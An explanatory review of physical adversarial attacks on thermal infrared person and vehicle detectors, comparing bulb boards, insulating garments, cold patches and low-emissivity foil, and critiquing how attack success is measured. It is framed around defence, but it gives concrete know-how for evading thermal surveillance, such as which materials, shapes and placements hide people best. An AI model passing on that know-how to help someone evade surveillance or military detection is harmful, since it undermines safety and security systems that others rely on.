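# Defending thermal infrared detectors against physical adversarial heat patterns

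## What does a thermal detector see, and how is an attack on it measured?

Thermal cameras form images from the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. They work without daylight or a lamp, so they are common in night-time surveillance, driver assistance, search and rescue, and military reconnaissance. Software often analyzes the images. In computer vision, a detector is a trained neural network that draws boxes around the people or vehicles in an image, while the hardware that captures the image is called the camera or sensor.

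In 2021 Zhu and colleagues showed that a board of small glowing bulbs could make such a detector miss a pedestrian. Other groups have since done the same with cold packs, insulation and metal foil. Work on defences started later. Strack, Waseda and colleagues describe their 2023 paper, *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, as the first study of how to protect infrared detection from patches. Judging any defence requires knowing what a warm or cold pattern can physically change in an image and what the published scores measure.

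### From surface to pixel

Every surface above absolute zero radiates, and a hotter one radiates more. A black body, an ideal surface that absorbs all radiation that falls on it, emits as much as any surface can at its temperature. Across all wavelengths, it emits a total of σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Real surfaces emit only a fraction of that, called the emissivity, ε. Skin and ordinary cloth have emissivities close to 1. *Emissivity Correction Changes the Maintenance Decision* (Ullah, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a study of electrical substations, lists 0.90 to 0.95 for glazed porcelain, 0.85 to 0.95 for intact paint and about 0.1 for clean aluminium.

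An opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb, and it absorbs exactly as well as it emits. Its reflectivity is therefore 1 − ε, and a surface of low emissivity is a mirror for heat. Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues (2014), in *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing*, put the pieces together as the total radiation W that reaches the camera:

$$W = \tau\,\varepsilon\,\sigma T_{obj}^4 \;+\; \tau\,(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma T_{refl}^4 \;+\; (1-\tau)\,\sigma T_{air}^4$$

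The first term is the radiation the object emits, and the second is radiation from the surroundings, at temperature T_refl, that reflects off the object. The air transmits a fraction τ of both and emits a little radiation itself, which is the last term.

For example, if the air is ignored, a surface at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 in surroundings at 10 °C emits and reflects a total of 473 watts per square metre, and looks like a black body at about 29 °C. With an emissivity of 0.1, the total is 376 watts per square metre, most of it reflected, and the surface appears to be at 12 °C, although it is still at 30 °C. If this low-emissivity surface faces a clear sky with an apparent temperature of −20 °C, it appears to be at −14 °C. Such a sky is realistic, since the apparent sky temperature ranged from about −22 to +21 °C in the outdoor images that Ullah and colleagues analysed.

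There are two ways to change how warm a body looks. Heaters, cold packs and insulation change the temperature of the outer surface, while foils and similar materials change its emissivity, ε, but not its temperature. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used panels whose emissivity shifts by 0.32 under a small voltage, and the camera recorded a difference of 2 to 3 °C between the panels' two states. The apparent temperature of a low-emissivity patch depends on what it reflects and so changes with the weather, which is awkward for both attacker and defender.

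The air's effect depends mostly on wavelength. Carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb nearly all radiation between 5 and 7.5 micrometres, so thermal cameras work on either side of that gap, in the mid-wave band (roughly 3 to 5 micrometres) or the long-wave band (8 to 14). The suitable band depends on the target's temperature. By Wien's law, the wavelength of peak emission, in metres, is 0.0029 divided by the temperature in kelvin. A person's surface at about 305 K therefore emits most strongly at 9.5 micrometres, well inside the long-wave band. Mid-wave cameras are usually chosen for hotter targets. Over short distances τ is close to 1, and Usamentiaga and colleagues note that the air's own emission then has little influence on the reading.

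Near-infrared cameras work differently from thermal cameras, although papers on both use the word "infrared" in their titles. At wavelengths around 1 micrometre, objects at everyday temperatures emit almost nothing, so the camera records reflected light, as an ordinary camera does. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) fooled traffic-sign recognition by shining a patterned infrared flashlight on the sign. The attack works because many vehicle cameras have no filter to block that light. Attacks of this kind don't use heat, so their results are not evidence about thermal detectors.

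No sensor responds equally to all wavelengths, so the fourth-power formula is only an approximation to what a camera registers. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, replace it with a sum over the camera's band, weighted by the sensor's response S(λ) at each wavelength λ. Their version omits the reflected term, which does little harm for skin and cloth and a great deal for foil. With that term restored, the signal from one point is

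$$\bar L = \int S(\lambda)\Big[\tau\big(\varepsilon\,B(\lambda,T_{obj}) + (1-\varepsilon)\,B(\lambda,T_{refl})\big) + L_{path}\Big]\,d\lambda$$

where B is the black-body radiation at that wavelength (Planck's law) and L_path is what the air adds. Emissivity and transmittance also vary with λ. For this reason a material that looks cold to a long-wave camera need not look equally cold to a mid-wave one, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of any mid-wave capability among the limits of their patch.

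The sensor turns this signal into a voltage, which the electronics convert to a number, typically with 14 bits, or 16,384 levels. Good cameras resolve differences of 0.02 to 0.05 °C. Many then map those levels to the 256 grey values of an ordinary image file, recalculating the mapping for every frame. In the simplest scheme, the coldest pixel becomes 0, the warmest becomes 255, and the rest fall in proportion. If a scene runs from 5 to 35 °C, a person whose surface reads 30 °C gets a grey value of about 210. If a hot exhaust at 85 °C then enters the frame, the same person's grey value drops to about 80.

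Because of this automatic contrast adjustment, a grey value in most detection datasets does not correspond to a fixed temperature. Laboratory work often avoids the problem. For example, *Digitalized Thermal Inspection Method of the Low-Frequency Stimulation Pads*, a study of heated therapy pads, fixed the grey scale to 25–45 °C for all images. Zhao and colleagues instead assume that the camera's output rises with the incoming signal, so warmer-looking things stay brighter than colder-looking ones within a frame. This assumption is reasonable if the camera applies the same contrast stretch to the whole image, but it can fail if the camera boosts contrast separately in each part.

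A very cold or very hot patch can become the coldest or hottest thing in the scene and shift the grey value of everything else, including the uncovered parts of the person. An attack test that pastes the patch into a finished image does not reproduce this shift.

### Coarse shapes, few grey levels

A colour photograph has three channels, and it shows fine detail because light from a lamp or the sun falls differently on every fold and grain. A thermal image has one channel and looks soft, partly because of how emitted and reflected radiation add up. If the surroundings are as warm as the object (T_refl = T_obj), the sum is εB + (1 − ε)B = B. Emissivity cancels out because the surface reflects more where it emits less, so a patterned surface looks blank.

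In real scenes temperatures do differ, but the differences obscure the fine relief. *Why are thermal images blurry (2023)* attributes this "ghosting effect" to cameras with a single broad band, which cannot separate surface texture from variations in temperature and material. In *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect (2026)*, a standard contrast-enhancement method made faces more visible but could not fully recover their texture.

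An attacker works under the same limits. Heat spreads sideways through material, thermal sensors have few pixels, and the attacker can alter only one channel. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude from these limits that a workable pattern must consist of smooth, large-scale shapes. Sheet materials hold a sharper edge than heaters but offer only two or three brightness levels. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) found that a piece of insulating material had an almost uniform grey value, so they treated brightness as fixed and optimised only the patch's shape and position on the body.

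How well a patch hides people depends on its contrast with the background. Chen and colleagues varied the grey level of a digital patch from 0 (black) to 1 (white) against a background of about 0.7. The black patch hid 82% of the people the detector had previously found, the white one hid 60%, and one at 0.6, close to the background, hid only 35%. In the same series of tests, a finer grid of cells did worse than a coarser one by 18 percentage points. Blur cannot explain that loss because no camera was involved, and Chen and colleagues attribute it to the optimiser getting stuck.

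Strack and colleagues see hope for defenders because the range of such simple patterns is small, and a model might learn to cope with most of it.

### What the detector puts out

A detector proposes many candidate boxes for each image. In the classic design, each box has a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class, such as person, car or bicycle. Software then discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, often 0.5, and merges those that overlap heavily.

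One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family and RetinaNet predict positions and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions and then classify each one. DETR-type detectors use a transformer, a network that relates every part of the image to every other, and need no separate step to merge duplicate detections. Several designs, including YOLOv8, fold the objectness score into the class score, so papers often use the single term "confidence".

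Thermal detectors also reuse much of what was developed for colour images. Strack and colleagues took a YOLOv5 model trained on colour photographs, copied the single thermal channel three times to fit the model's input, and trained it further on thermal images. Starting from a colour model helps because labelled thermal images are scarce.

An attacker can try to hide a person by changing the class from "person" to something else, or by pushing the objectness score below the threshold so that no box appears. Thys and colleagues, working on colour images, found lowering objectness more effective, and the leading thermal attacks adopted this method. Changing the class leaves a box that still alerts an operator, and a model trained only on people has no other class to assign. Several overlapping boxes usually cover the same person, so Wei and colleagues minimise the highest confidence among them.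 Once the strongest box falls below the threshold, all the others are below it too.

### How an attacker searches for a pattern

Strack and colleagues write the search for a patch p as

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(A(p,x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image and y its correct labels, both drawn from a collection D. A(p, x) is the image with the patch p pasted in, f_θ is the detector with parameters θ, and the loss J grows as the detector's output moves further from the correct labels. 𝔼 is the average over D. Researchers call p a universal patch because the same p must work on every image. Some attacks, including that of Wei and colleagues, instead solve for a separate shape for each pedestrian image. This is easier for the attacker but less realistic, since a person can't change clothes for every frame.

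A patch optimised this way may work on the stored images and fail on a street, where the wearer turns, walks off and creases the fabric. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation: during the search, the program distorts each patched image at random and averages over the distortions as well. In the notation above, the objective of Hu and colleagues becomes

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Gamma}\Big[\varphi\big(\Gamma(A(p,x))\big)\Big]$$

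where φ is the detector's confidence in the person and Γ is a random mixture of scaling, shifting, sensor noise and a cloth-like warp. In practice the program takes a plain average over N images with L distortions each. A pattern that works only from straight ahead keeps a high average confidence and loses out to one that works moderately well from everywhere. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images (2026)* goes further and renders three-dimensional models of people and clothing, built from real infrared photographs.

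The averaging protects a pattern only against the distortions its designers simulated. The clothing from the three-dimensional approach still lost much of its effect when something covered a large part of it or when the wearer was so far away that the pattern blurred.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can compute in which direction to change each part of the pattern. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and works by trial and error, submitting an image, reading the score and adjusting the pattern. Hu and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues both assume that a black-box attacker can read numerical confidence scores, which people under surveillance would not normally see. An attacker without those scores can build a pattern against a substitute model, but it may not work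 on the real detector.

### Two scores that do not measure the same thing

Papers on attacks mostly report the attack success rate (ASR). Hu and colleagues define it as the share of targets detected before the attack whose confidence falls below 0.5 during the attack. If a detector finds 50 people without the pattern and 20 of them stay above 0.5 with it, the ASR is 60%.

Papers on defences mostly report average precision (AP), which is calculated from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people it finds. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 50% of the area the two cover together. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at each threshold. With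 several classes, mAP50 is the mean of their APs at that 50% overlap.

Because AP runs through all thresholds and counts false alarms, while ASR fixes one threshold and ignores them, the two can part company completely. Imagine ten people, all found at first with high confidence and no false boxes:

| What the attack does | ASR at threshold 0.5 | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten boxes disappear entirely | 60% | 0.40 |
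| The same six scores fall to 0.4, and no false box appears | 60% | 1.00 |
| All ten scores stay at 0.6, and ten false boxes appear at 0.9 | 0% | 0.50 |

In the middle row every true box is still in the list and nothing false outranks it, so AP registers no damage, although an operator working at a threshold of 0.5 would miss six people. In the bottom row the operator misses nobody but gets ten false alarms. (The 0.50 follows the common convention of crediting each recall level with the best precision available at that level or beyond, here ten right boxes out of twenty.)

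The same thing happens with real detectors. Chen and colleagues tested one patch on seven models. Faster R-CNN ended with an AP of 14.36% and an ASR of 59.57%, and YOLOv5 with an AP of 37.77% and an ASR of 81.18%. Faster R-CNN held up better by ASR, which Chen and colleagues credit to partial resistance from its two-stage design, but it had the lowest AP of the seven. Misplaced boxes could explain the discrepancy, since a box that slides off its target counts against AP but may still pass a test based only on confidence. Without a count of false and misplaced boxes, though, we can't tell which model would be more useful to a guard.

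ASR figures cannot safely be compared even with each other, because confidence thresholds vary. Wei and colleagues use 0.5 in most tests and 0.7 in one comparison with an earlier attack, while Chen and colleagues use 0.3 in physical trials. A person detected with confidence 0.6 counts as a successful attack at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5. Wei and colleagues also count images or video frames, and two hundred frames from one twenty-second recording are much weaker evidence than two hundred different people.

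The choice of scenes can affect results more than any of this. Strack and colleagues treat digital tests as an upper bound on what a physical pattern can do, because fabric, pose and materials only weaken the attack. That is reasonable when the scenes are identical. But the pattern of Hu and colleagues hid 62% of pedestrians from YOLOv3 in digital tests on a driving dataset and 93% in physical trials at less than nine metres, so the trials must have been easier. The headline result of *AdvDyn* also mixes sources. Its 95.59% ASR comes from the group's own images, while the 60.51-point fall in AP quoted beside it comes from a public dataset on which the ASR was 81.18%.

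Averaging over classes also hides a large drop in any one class. In a dataset with six classes, a patch that cuts the AP for people from 80 to 20 without affecting the other five classes lowers mAP50 by only 10 points.

### The test images

Six public collections recur in this research:

- **FLIR ADAS**: street scenes for driver assistance. The much-used version 1.3 has 10,228 thermal images with people, bicycles, cars and dogs.
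- **KAIST**: 95,328 matched pairs of colour and thermal images, with 1,182 different pedestrians.
- **LLVIP**: night scenes in low light.
- **M3FD**: 4,200 image pairs, thermal and colour, in varied weather, with six classes from people to trucks.
- **MFNet**: scenes with cluttered backgrounds and targets of very different sizes.
- **CVC-14**: pedestrian images, from which Strack and colleagues picked and labelled 97 for one of their tests.

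Most authors use only part of these datasets. For FLIR ADAS, Strack and colleagues and Hu and colleagues kept only people taller than 120 pixels, because very small figures make training and scoring unstable. That left Strack and colleagues with 84 test images showing 154 people. Everyone in that set stands fairly close to the camera, and detecting one more or one fewer person changes the detection rate by 0.6 percentage points.

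## How do heat patterns hide people?

Even a blank sheet of cardboard makes a person harder to detect if they hold it in front of them. Designers of heat patterns claim that arranging warm and cool areas in a particular way works much better. Testing that claim requires repeating the trial with the same material arranged at random, or with a plain cover of the same size. A few groups ran these controls with real people in front of a camera, while others ran them only on stored images, using a program to paste in the pattern.

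### Heaters

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, began by copying the usual method for colour photographs and let the optimiser set every pixel of a grey patch. The result cut the accuracy of a YOLOv3 detector by 74.57% on stored images, but it looked like noise, and no arrangement of heaters can reproduce that. They then started from what a heater can do. To a thermal camera, a small lit bulb on a board is a bright spot that fades smoothly outwards, and its profile closely fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. A board with M bulbs therefore looks like

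$$P(x,y) = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{M} s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-a_i)^2+(y-b_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where μ is the grey level of the bare board, s and σ are the measured brightness and width of a spot, and (a_i, b_i) is the position of bulb i. Only the positions are free, so the optimiser has about a thousandth as many numbers to adjust as in the pixel patch. The simpler pattern did less damage on stored images, an AP loss of 64.12%, but it was possible to build. A blank patch of the same size cost the detector 29.69%.

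For the physical test, actors walked the same path three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with no board. Twenty short videos, half of them indoors, gave 1,853 frames for each condition. The bulb board cut AP by 34.48% and the blank board by 14.91%, so holding up a blank board had more than two-fifths of the effect of the bulb board.

The same group later put heating film into clothes, which leaves the wearer's hands free. Both kinds of heater need power, and Chen and colleagues add that heat also escapes into the air, making the pattern's temperature drift. Most later designs block or remove heat rather than add it.

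### Insulation

An insulating layer slows heat flow from the body, so its outer surface stays closer to air temperature and looks dark in cool surroundings. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, used aerogel, a very light, porous insulator, to make a garment patterned with light and dark squares like a QR code. The bulb board had worked only from the front, so the group designed the garment to work from all sides by optimising one tile that repeats across the cloth. Because a camera captures only the part of a garment that faces it, they tested random crops of the pattern during the search.

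This study has the fullest set of physical controls among the early attacks. Five volunteers wore four outfits and turned on the spot at three distances from the camera. The optimised pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 64.6%. A random arrangement of squares lowered it by 28.3%, a fully insulated garment by 22.8% and ordinary clothes by 4.0%.

The fully insulated garment hid people much less well than the pattern, even though it blocked more body heat (just under half of the pattern's squares were insulating). So blocking heat can't be the main mechanism. A uniformly dark torso still has the outline of a torso, with a warm head above it, and that may be enough for the detector. The pattern breaks the torso into pieces that don't look like a person when taken together.

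In 2023 Wei and colleagues replaced the garment with a plain piece of insulation and looked for the best shape and position for it. They tested the effects of shape and position separately on stored images. The best shape in the best position hid 93.60% of people, and in random positions it hid 59.68%. Squares, triangles and other simple shapes hid 54.16% in the best position and nobody in random positions.

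Their physical trials had no such comparison. With the person standing indoors, four metres away and facing the camera, YOLOv3 missed them in 94.67% of frames. The rate fell to 83.38% when the camera moved 30 degrees to the side and to 76.70% when the person sat down, as expected for a shape fitted to a single view. Chen and colleagues later ran the same method against YOLOv5, limiting the patch to the same area as their own, and it hid only 23.66% of people. Either the newer detector is much harder to fool this way or the method depends heavily on its settings, but the comparison doesn't show which.

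### Pastes and cold patches

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which came from a different team than the insulating patches, used warming and cooling pastes that people can wear under their clothes. Each paste appears in the camera image as a plain bright or dark block. The blocks have no texture to design, so the search covers only their size, shape and position.

The search for a design is black-box and uses particle swarm optimisation. The program keeps a population of candidate designs and, in every round, moves each one slightly towards its own best version so far and towards the best design in the population.

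Wei and colleagues tested their optimised blocks and randomly placed ones against YOLOv5 on stored images, across a wide range of block sizes. With five blocks, each a tenth of the person's height on a side, the optimised design had an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.2%, compared with 19.3% for random placement. When the side grew to 16% of the person's height, the rates rose to 77.8% and 46.8%, but an intermediate arrangement that they call "manual-random" also reached 77.8%. Careful optimisation therefore adds little once the blocks cover enough of the body.

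*Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack, AdvIB, which uses fewer blocks and places them on the front, side and back of the body. Against YOLOv3, it hid 93.0% of people seen from the front, averaged over four distances, compared with the 64.8% the paper lists for HotCold Block. At other angles, AdvIB's success rate varied and fell as low as 40.8%.

The AdvIB figures need care for two reasons. First, the attack was compared with random blocks only in digital tests. At the setting later used on real people, random blocks reached an ASR of 44.6%, nearly as high as the 49.2% for optimised blocks, though the gap in AP was wider (57.4% remained under random blocks and 39.8% under optimised ones). Second, the attack looks much stronger by ASR than by AP. In the frontal trials that gave the 93.0% ASR, AP fell by only 34.9 points, about as much as the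 bulb board's 34.48%. Comparing AdvIB's ASR with the bulb board's AP drop would make AdvIB look nearly three times as strong.

Later designs kept the cold patches and changed their geometry, first to curves (2024) and then to grids (2025).

### Low-emissivity patterns

*AdvDyn* (October 2026) uses low-emissivity surfaces, which look cold without being cold. Its optimiser lowers the detector's confidence indirectly, by searching for a pattern that makes the detector's internal features for the person resemble those for the background. These features are the numbers that the network computes for each part of the image.

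On stored images, the pattern worked far better than covering alone. Against YOLOv5, it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.18%, compared with 5.43% for randomly placed patches. In a separate series of tests, a plain black square of equal size did about 41 points worse than the pattern. With foil patches on real people, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 94.45% indoors, 82.42% among vegetation and 52.78% in city streets. They used a low confidence threshold, which made it harder for an attack to succeed, but they didn't test a plain or random foil patch on a person for comparison.

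They blame the poor result in the city on the background, because the edges and regular shapes of buildings interfere with the pattern's effect on the detector. The foil may also reflect heat from warm walls, which would reduce its contrast with the body.

Their remedy is to switch patterns to suit the scene. They optimised one pattern for vegetation and one for streets, and tested both first in foil and then on panels whose emissivity changes with voltage:

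| Pattern | ASR among vegetation | ASR in streets |
|---|---|---|
| General pattern, foil | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Vegetation pattern, foil | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Street pattern, foil | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Vegetation pattern, switchable panels | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Street pattern, switchable panels | 68.63% | 56.25% |

Matching the pattern to the scene clearly helps, and the wrong foil pattern loses most of its effect in a street. The switchable panels are less impressive. Even when displaying the right pattern, they matched the general foil patch among vegetation and beat it by only 3.5 points in streets. Dynamic patches reach up to 91.55% according to the abstract, but the highest result listed for the panels is 82.35%. The panels have a coarser grid than the foil patches and a modest range of emissivity, so better hardware might close the gap.

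### From one photograph to everybody

The insulating patches, HotCold Block and AdvIB all use a pattern fitted to one image of one person, so the pattern may stop working when the wearer turns round or someone else puts it on.

UPPA, published by Hu and colleagues in 2026, uses a single pattern of cold patches for everyone. They used particle swarm optimization to find the pattern that most lowers the detector's average confidence across a dataset. The bulb board and the aerogel clothing also came from searches over many people, so Hu and colleagues overstate UPPA's novelty when they call it the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detection. UPPA differs from them in needing only the detector's confidence scores and in using cold patches that require no power.

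The pattern is a grid of cells. The search determines which cells are cold and how far each edge bows inwards or outwards, within a limit that keeps neighbouring cells from running into each other. Curved edges suit a medium that can't hold fine detail. Against YOLOv3 on FLIR images, straight edges gave an ASR of 52.23% and simple curves 62.42%. More elaborate curves did worse than either, at 39% to 47%, perhaps because they split the cold area into fragments.

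The search method mattered less, and an attacker evidently doesn't need a clever optimiser. Random sampling, which tries many patterns from the same family of shapes and keeps the best, produced one with an ASR of 55.41%, only seven points below the particle swarm.

Hu and colleagues also tested the older designs under the one-pattern rule. UPPA averaged 55.40% over five datasets. HotCold Block came second at about 45%, so the newer curve and grid designs did no better than the original blocks by this measure.

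In physical trials with YOLOv3, Hu and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 92.59%, though their separate results for each distance average closer to 95%. The trials included no blank or random cold patches. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image drove the detector's response. Without the patches, activity centred on the torso. With them, it became weak and diffuse and did not move to another object. This fits the idea that the pattern breaks up the continuous warm shape the detector relies on.

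The other universal design of 2026 is a garment. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* comes from the group that made the bulb board and the aerogel clothing. Those earlier patterns were optimized as flat images, which ignored the shape of the body. The new search uses a three-dimensional model of a person in a coat with small squares of insulation on it. The program renders the model from every direction against real street backgrounds and randomly varies the coat's thermal appearance between day and night and between indoors and outdoors. Because the renderer is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small shift of each square would change the detector's confidence, then move the squares to lower it.

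The insulation sits inside the coat, which looks ordinary to the eye. The test used 6,000 images from 100 videos of volunteers turning on the spot in the optimised coat, a coat with randomly placed squares or an ordinary coat. YOLOv9 missed the wearer of the optimised coat in 80.11% of images indoors and 76.85% outdoors, compared with 26.53% and 23.03% for the random coat. The optimised coat's attack success rate was above 77% at every angle tested, but it fell from 81.06% to 60.79% when the wearer crossed their arms over their chest.

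### How much of the effect comes from the pattern?

Three studies tested both the optimised pattern and a comparable cover on people. The first two report the fall in AP and the third reports ASR, so the table's figures are comparable only within each row.

| Physical test | Optimised pattern | Random arrangement | Plain cover | Ordinary clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, YOLOv3, fall in AP | 34.48% | not tested | 14.91% | not tested |
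| Aerogel clothing, YOLOv3, fall in AP | 64.6% | 28.3% | 22.8% | 4.0% |
| Coat designed in three dimensions, YOLOv9, ASR indoors | 80.11% | 26.53% | not tested | 7.12% |
| The same coat, ASR outdoors | 76.85% | 23.03% | not tested | 8.38% |

The optimised pattern was always more than twice as effective as the best control, so the arrangement matters. Covering the body also matters, since the best control achieved 30% to 44% of the optimised pattern's effect. The coat study's attack success rate counts everyone the detector fails to find, including people it would have missed in any clothes, so some of the misses are unrelated to insulation. This is why ordinary coats score 7% to 8%.

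In the digital tests of the coat, adding two-thirds more insulating squares lowered the ASR slightly, from 86.38% to 83.73%. Together with the weak result of the fully insulated garment, this suggests that the detector responds more to the contrast between covered and uncovered areas than to the overall loss of heat.

The highest physical success rates come from studies without these controls: 94.67% for the insulating patches, 94.45% for foil indoors, 93.0% for AdvIB from the front and 92.59% for UPPA. The patterns may well account for much of this success. For AdvIB, though, optimised and random blocks differed little in digital tests, so most of the effect could come from putting cold and hot objects on a person at close range. This matters to a defender because anyone can wear cold packs at random without knowing anything about the model.

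### Which detectors resist better?

Hu and colleagues ran UPPA against nine detectors, optimising a separate universal pattern for each. On the same FLIR images, the ASR was 89.91% for Faster R-CNN and 20.20% for DETR. The two had almost the same clean AP, 90.8% and 91.2%, so ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the gap. The ASR was also high for the other two-stage detectors, at 75.00% and 85.05%, and low for the other transformer, Deformable DETR, at 23.24%. One-stage detectors ranged from 42.14% for YOLOX to 86.45% for YOLOF.

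Hu and colleagues explain the difference by how the networks process an image. A convolutional network, the type behind all seven of the other detectors, recognizes a person by combining information from small areas, such as the edge of a shoulder or a stretch of warm torso. Smooth cold blocks interrupt these local shapes. A transformer uses the whole image at once, so the disturbed region matters less relative to the head, the legs and the surroundings. The AdvIB study also found DETR the most resistant of its six detectors and suggested its transformer design as a possible reason.

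Results for three detectors that appear in several studies support part of this account. All are digital ASRs on FLIR images:

| Detector | UPPA | AdvIB | *AdvDyn* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 89.91% | 45.1% | 59.57% |
| RetinaNet (one-stage) | 44.30% | 78.8% | 85.83% |
| DETR (transformer) | 20.20% | 32.1% | 49.54% |

DETR, a transformer, is the hardest of the three to fool in every column. The order of the other two varies between columns, so neither one-stage nor two-stage designs are consistently harder to fool. Transformers are not always the safest choice either. In the *AdvDyn* tests, the convolutional YOLOv8 missed only 23.95% of people, less than half as many as DETR. Chen and colleagues credit this to the way YOLOv8 combines features at several scales.

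DETR's advantage also depends on the images. On LLVIP, the collection of night scenes, UPPA hid 61.54% of people from DETR and 72.22% from Deformable DETR, but only 45.45% from YOLOv3. This suggests that attention across the whole image is not enough by itself to dilute a local disturbance.

The aerogel study gives another explanation, which is that its patterns failed on a transformer because the group had designed them on convolutional detectors. A pattern made for YOLOv3 lowered the AP of Deformable DETR by 13.7% on stored images. Designing the pattern on four convolutional detectors at once increased this drop to only 24.7%, while the drop for RetinaNet rose from 25.3% to 58.2%.

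The three-dimensional coat had a digital attack success rate of 29.75% against DETR when the group optimised it on YOLOv9 alone. The rate rose to 81.03% when the group optimised it on YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR together. Deformable DETR is a transformer, like DETR, but the group did not use DETR itself in the design.

That can't be the full explanation, because Hu and colleagues optimised a version of UPPA directly on DETR and still hid only 20.20% of people. But the two attacks also differ in strength. UPPA's search ran for ten rounds with fifty candidates and used only confidence scores, and its pattern covers a limited area. The coat surrounds the body, and its designers could calculate which way to move every square. DETR seems much better at withstanding a small, coarse pattern from a short search than a large one designed with full access to a related model.

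The same holds in physical trials, at least for DINO, another DETR-type detector. The coat designed using YOLOv9 hid 18.55% of people from DINO, and the coat designed using all three detectors hid 57.29%.

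## How do heat patterns hide vehicles?

A car's temperature changes much more during the day than a person's body temperature. A running engine heats the bonnet and exhaust while most of the car's body stays near air temperature. Tyres warm up as they flex on the road, and brakes warm up from friction. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated surfaces as thermal cues that can reveal a camouflaged vehicle. Most of these cues fade after the vehicle parks, so a detector has to recognise the same car in several thermal states.

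Sunlight adds a pattern of its own. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, estimate the temperature of a sunlit surface by balancing the sunlight it absorbs against the heat it radiates:

$$T_{surface} = \left(\frac{\alpha G}{\varepsilon\sigma} + T_{air}^4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here G is the sunlight's strength in watts per square metre and α is the share of it that the surface absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. If G is 800, the emissivity ε is 0.9 and the air is at 25 °C, the formula gives 112 °C for a black panel and 51 °C for a white one. Real panels stay much cooler because the air also carries heat away, which the formula leaves out, but the black panel is still hotter. After dark this difference fades, since paints of all colours emit about equally well in the thermal bands.

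A car's rigid shape partly helps the attacker. A pattern on it doesn't crease or get covered by crossed arms, as a pattern on clothing can, and a model measured from one car fits every other car of that type. But people and cameras see cars from all sides, and drones see them from above, so a pattern on one panel has no effect from angles where that panel is out of sight.

### Why bare metal looks cold

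Aluminium foil on a warm car looks cold to a thermal camera because it emits little and mostly reflects its surroundings. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put the emissivity at about 0.8 for a car's surface and 0.1 for aluminium. If paint and foil have the same temperature and face the same way, and the air between car and camera is ignored, the difference in radiation between them is

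$$W_{paint} - W_{foil} = (0.8 - 0.1)\,\sigma\,\left(T_{obj}^4 - T_{refl}^4\right)$$

The contrast therefore depends on how much warmer the car is than whatever it reflects. If the two are equally warm, the foil is invisible. If the car is colder than its surroundings, the foil looks warm. The table applies the equation to a bonnet in three situations, with assumed temperatures:

| Bonnet | What it reflects | Paint appears to be at | Foil appears to be at |
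|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C, engine running | Clear sky, −10 °C | 41 °C | −2 °C |
| 50 °C, engine running | Garage ceiling, 20 °C | 45 °C | 23 °C |
| 25 °C, engine cold | Garage ceiling, 20 °C | 24 °C | 21 °C |

The contrast is over 40 degrees outdoors, half that under a roof, and almost zero once the engine has cooled. It also depends on which way the surface faces, because a door reflects mostly the ground and nearby buildings, which are usually warmer than the sky.

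*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) calculates a material's brightness from emission alone, on the grounds that emission dominates when an object is warmer than its surroundings. That is true of paint but not of foil. In the first row of the table, the foil emits 62 watts per square metre and reflects 245. Without the reflected part, it would appear to be at −91 °C. *MEC-Patch* also concludes that a change in temperature rescales the whole pattern but preserves its relative contrast. But when reflection is included, the pattern fades as the car approaches the temperature of its surroundings.

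Metal can interfere with thermal detection even if nobody has optimised the metal's shape. In one example from Wang and colleagues, their thermal detector missed a camouflaged metal tank, which they attribute to the metal's low emissivity. Across all five types of camouflaged vehicle in their dataset, the detector had a recall of only 52%. The vehicles covered only about 0.01% to 0.03% of the image area in one of the accompanying cameras, so their small size probably explains many of the misses.

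### An insulating patch seen from above

In 2023, Wei and colleagues ran the first physical test on vehicles, applying the method behind their insulating patch for people to vehicle detection in aerial images. They used Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a detector that rotates its boxes to match each object's orientation, because cars seen from above can point in any direction, while pedestrians fit in upright boxes.

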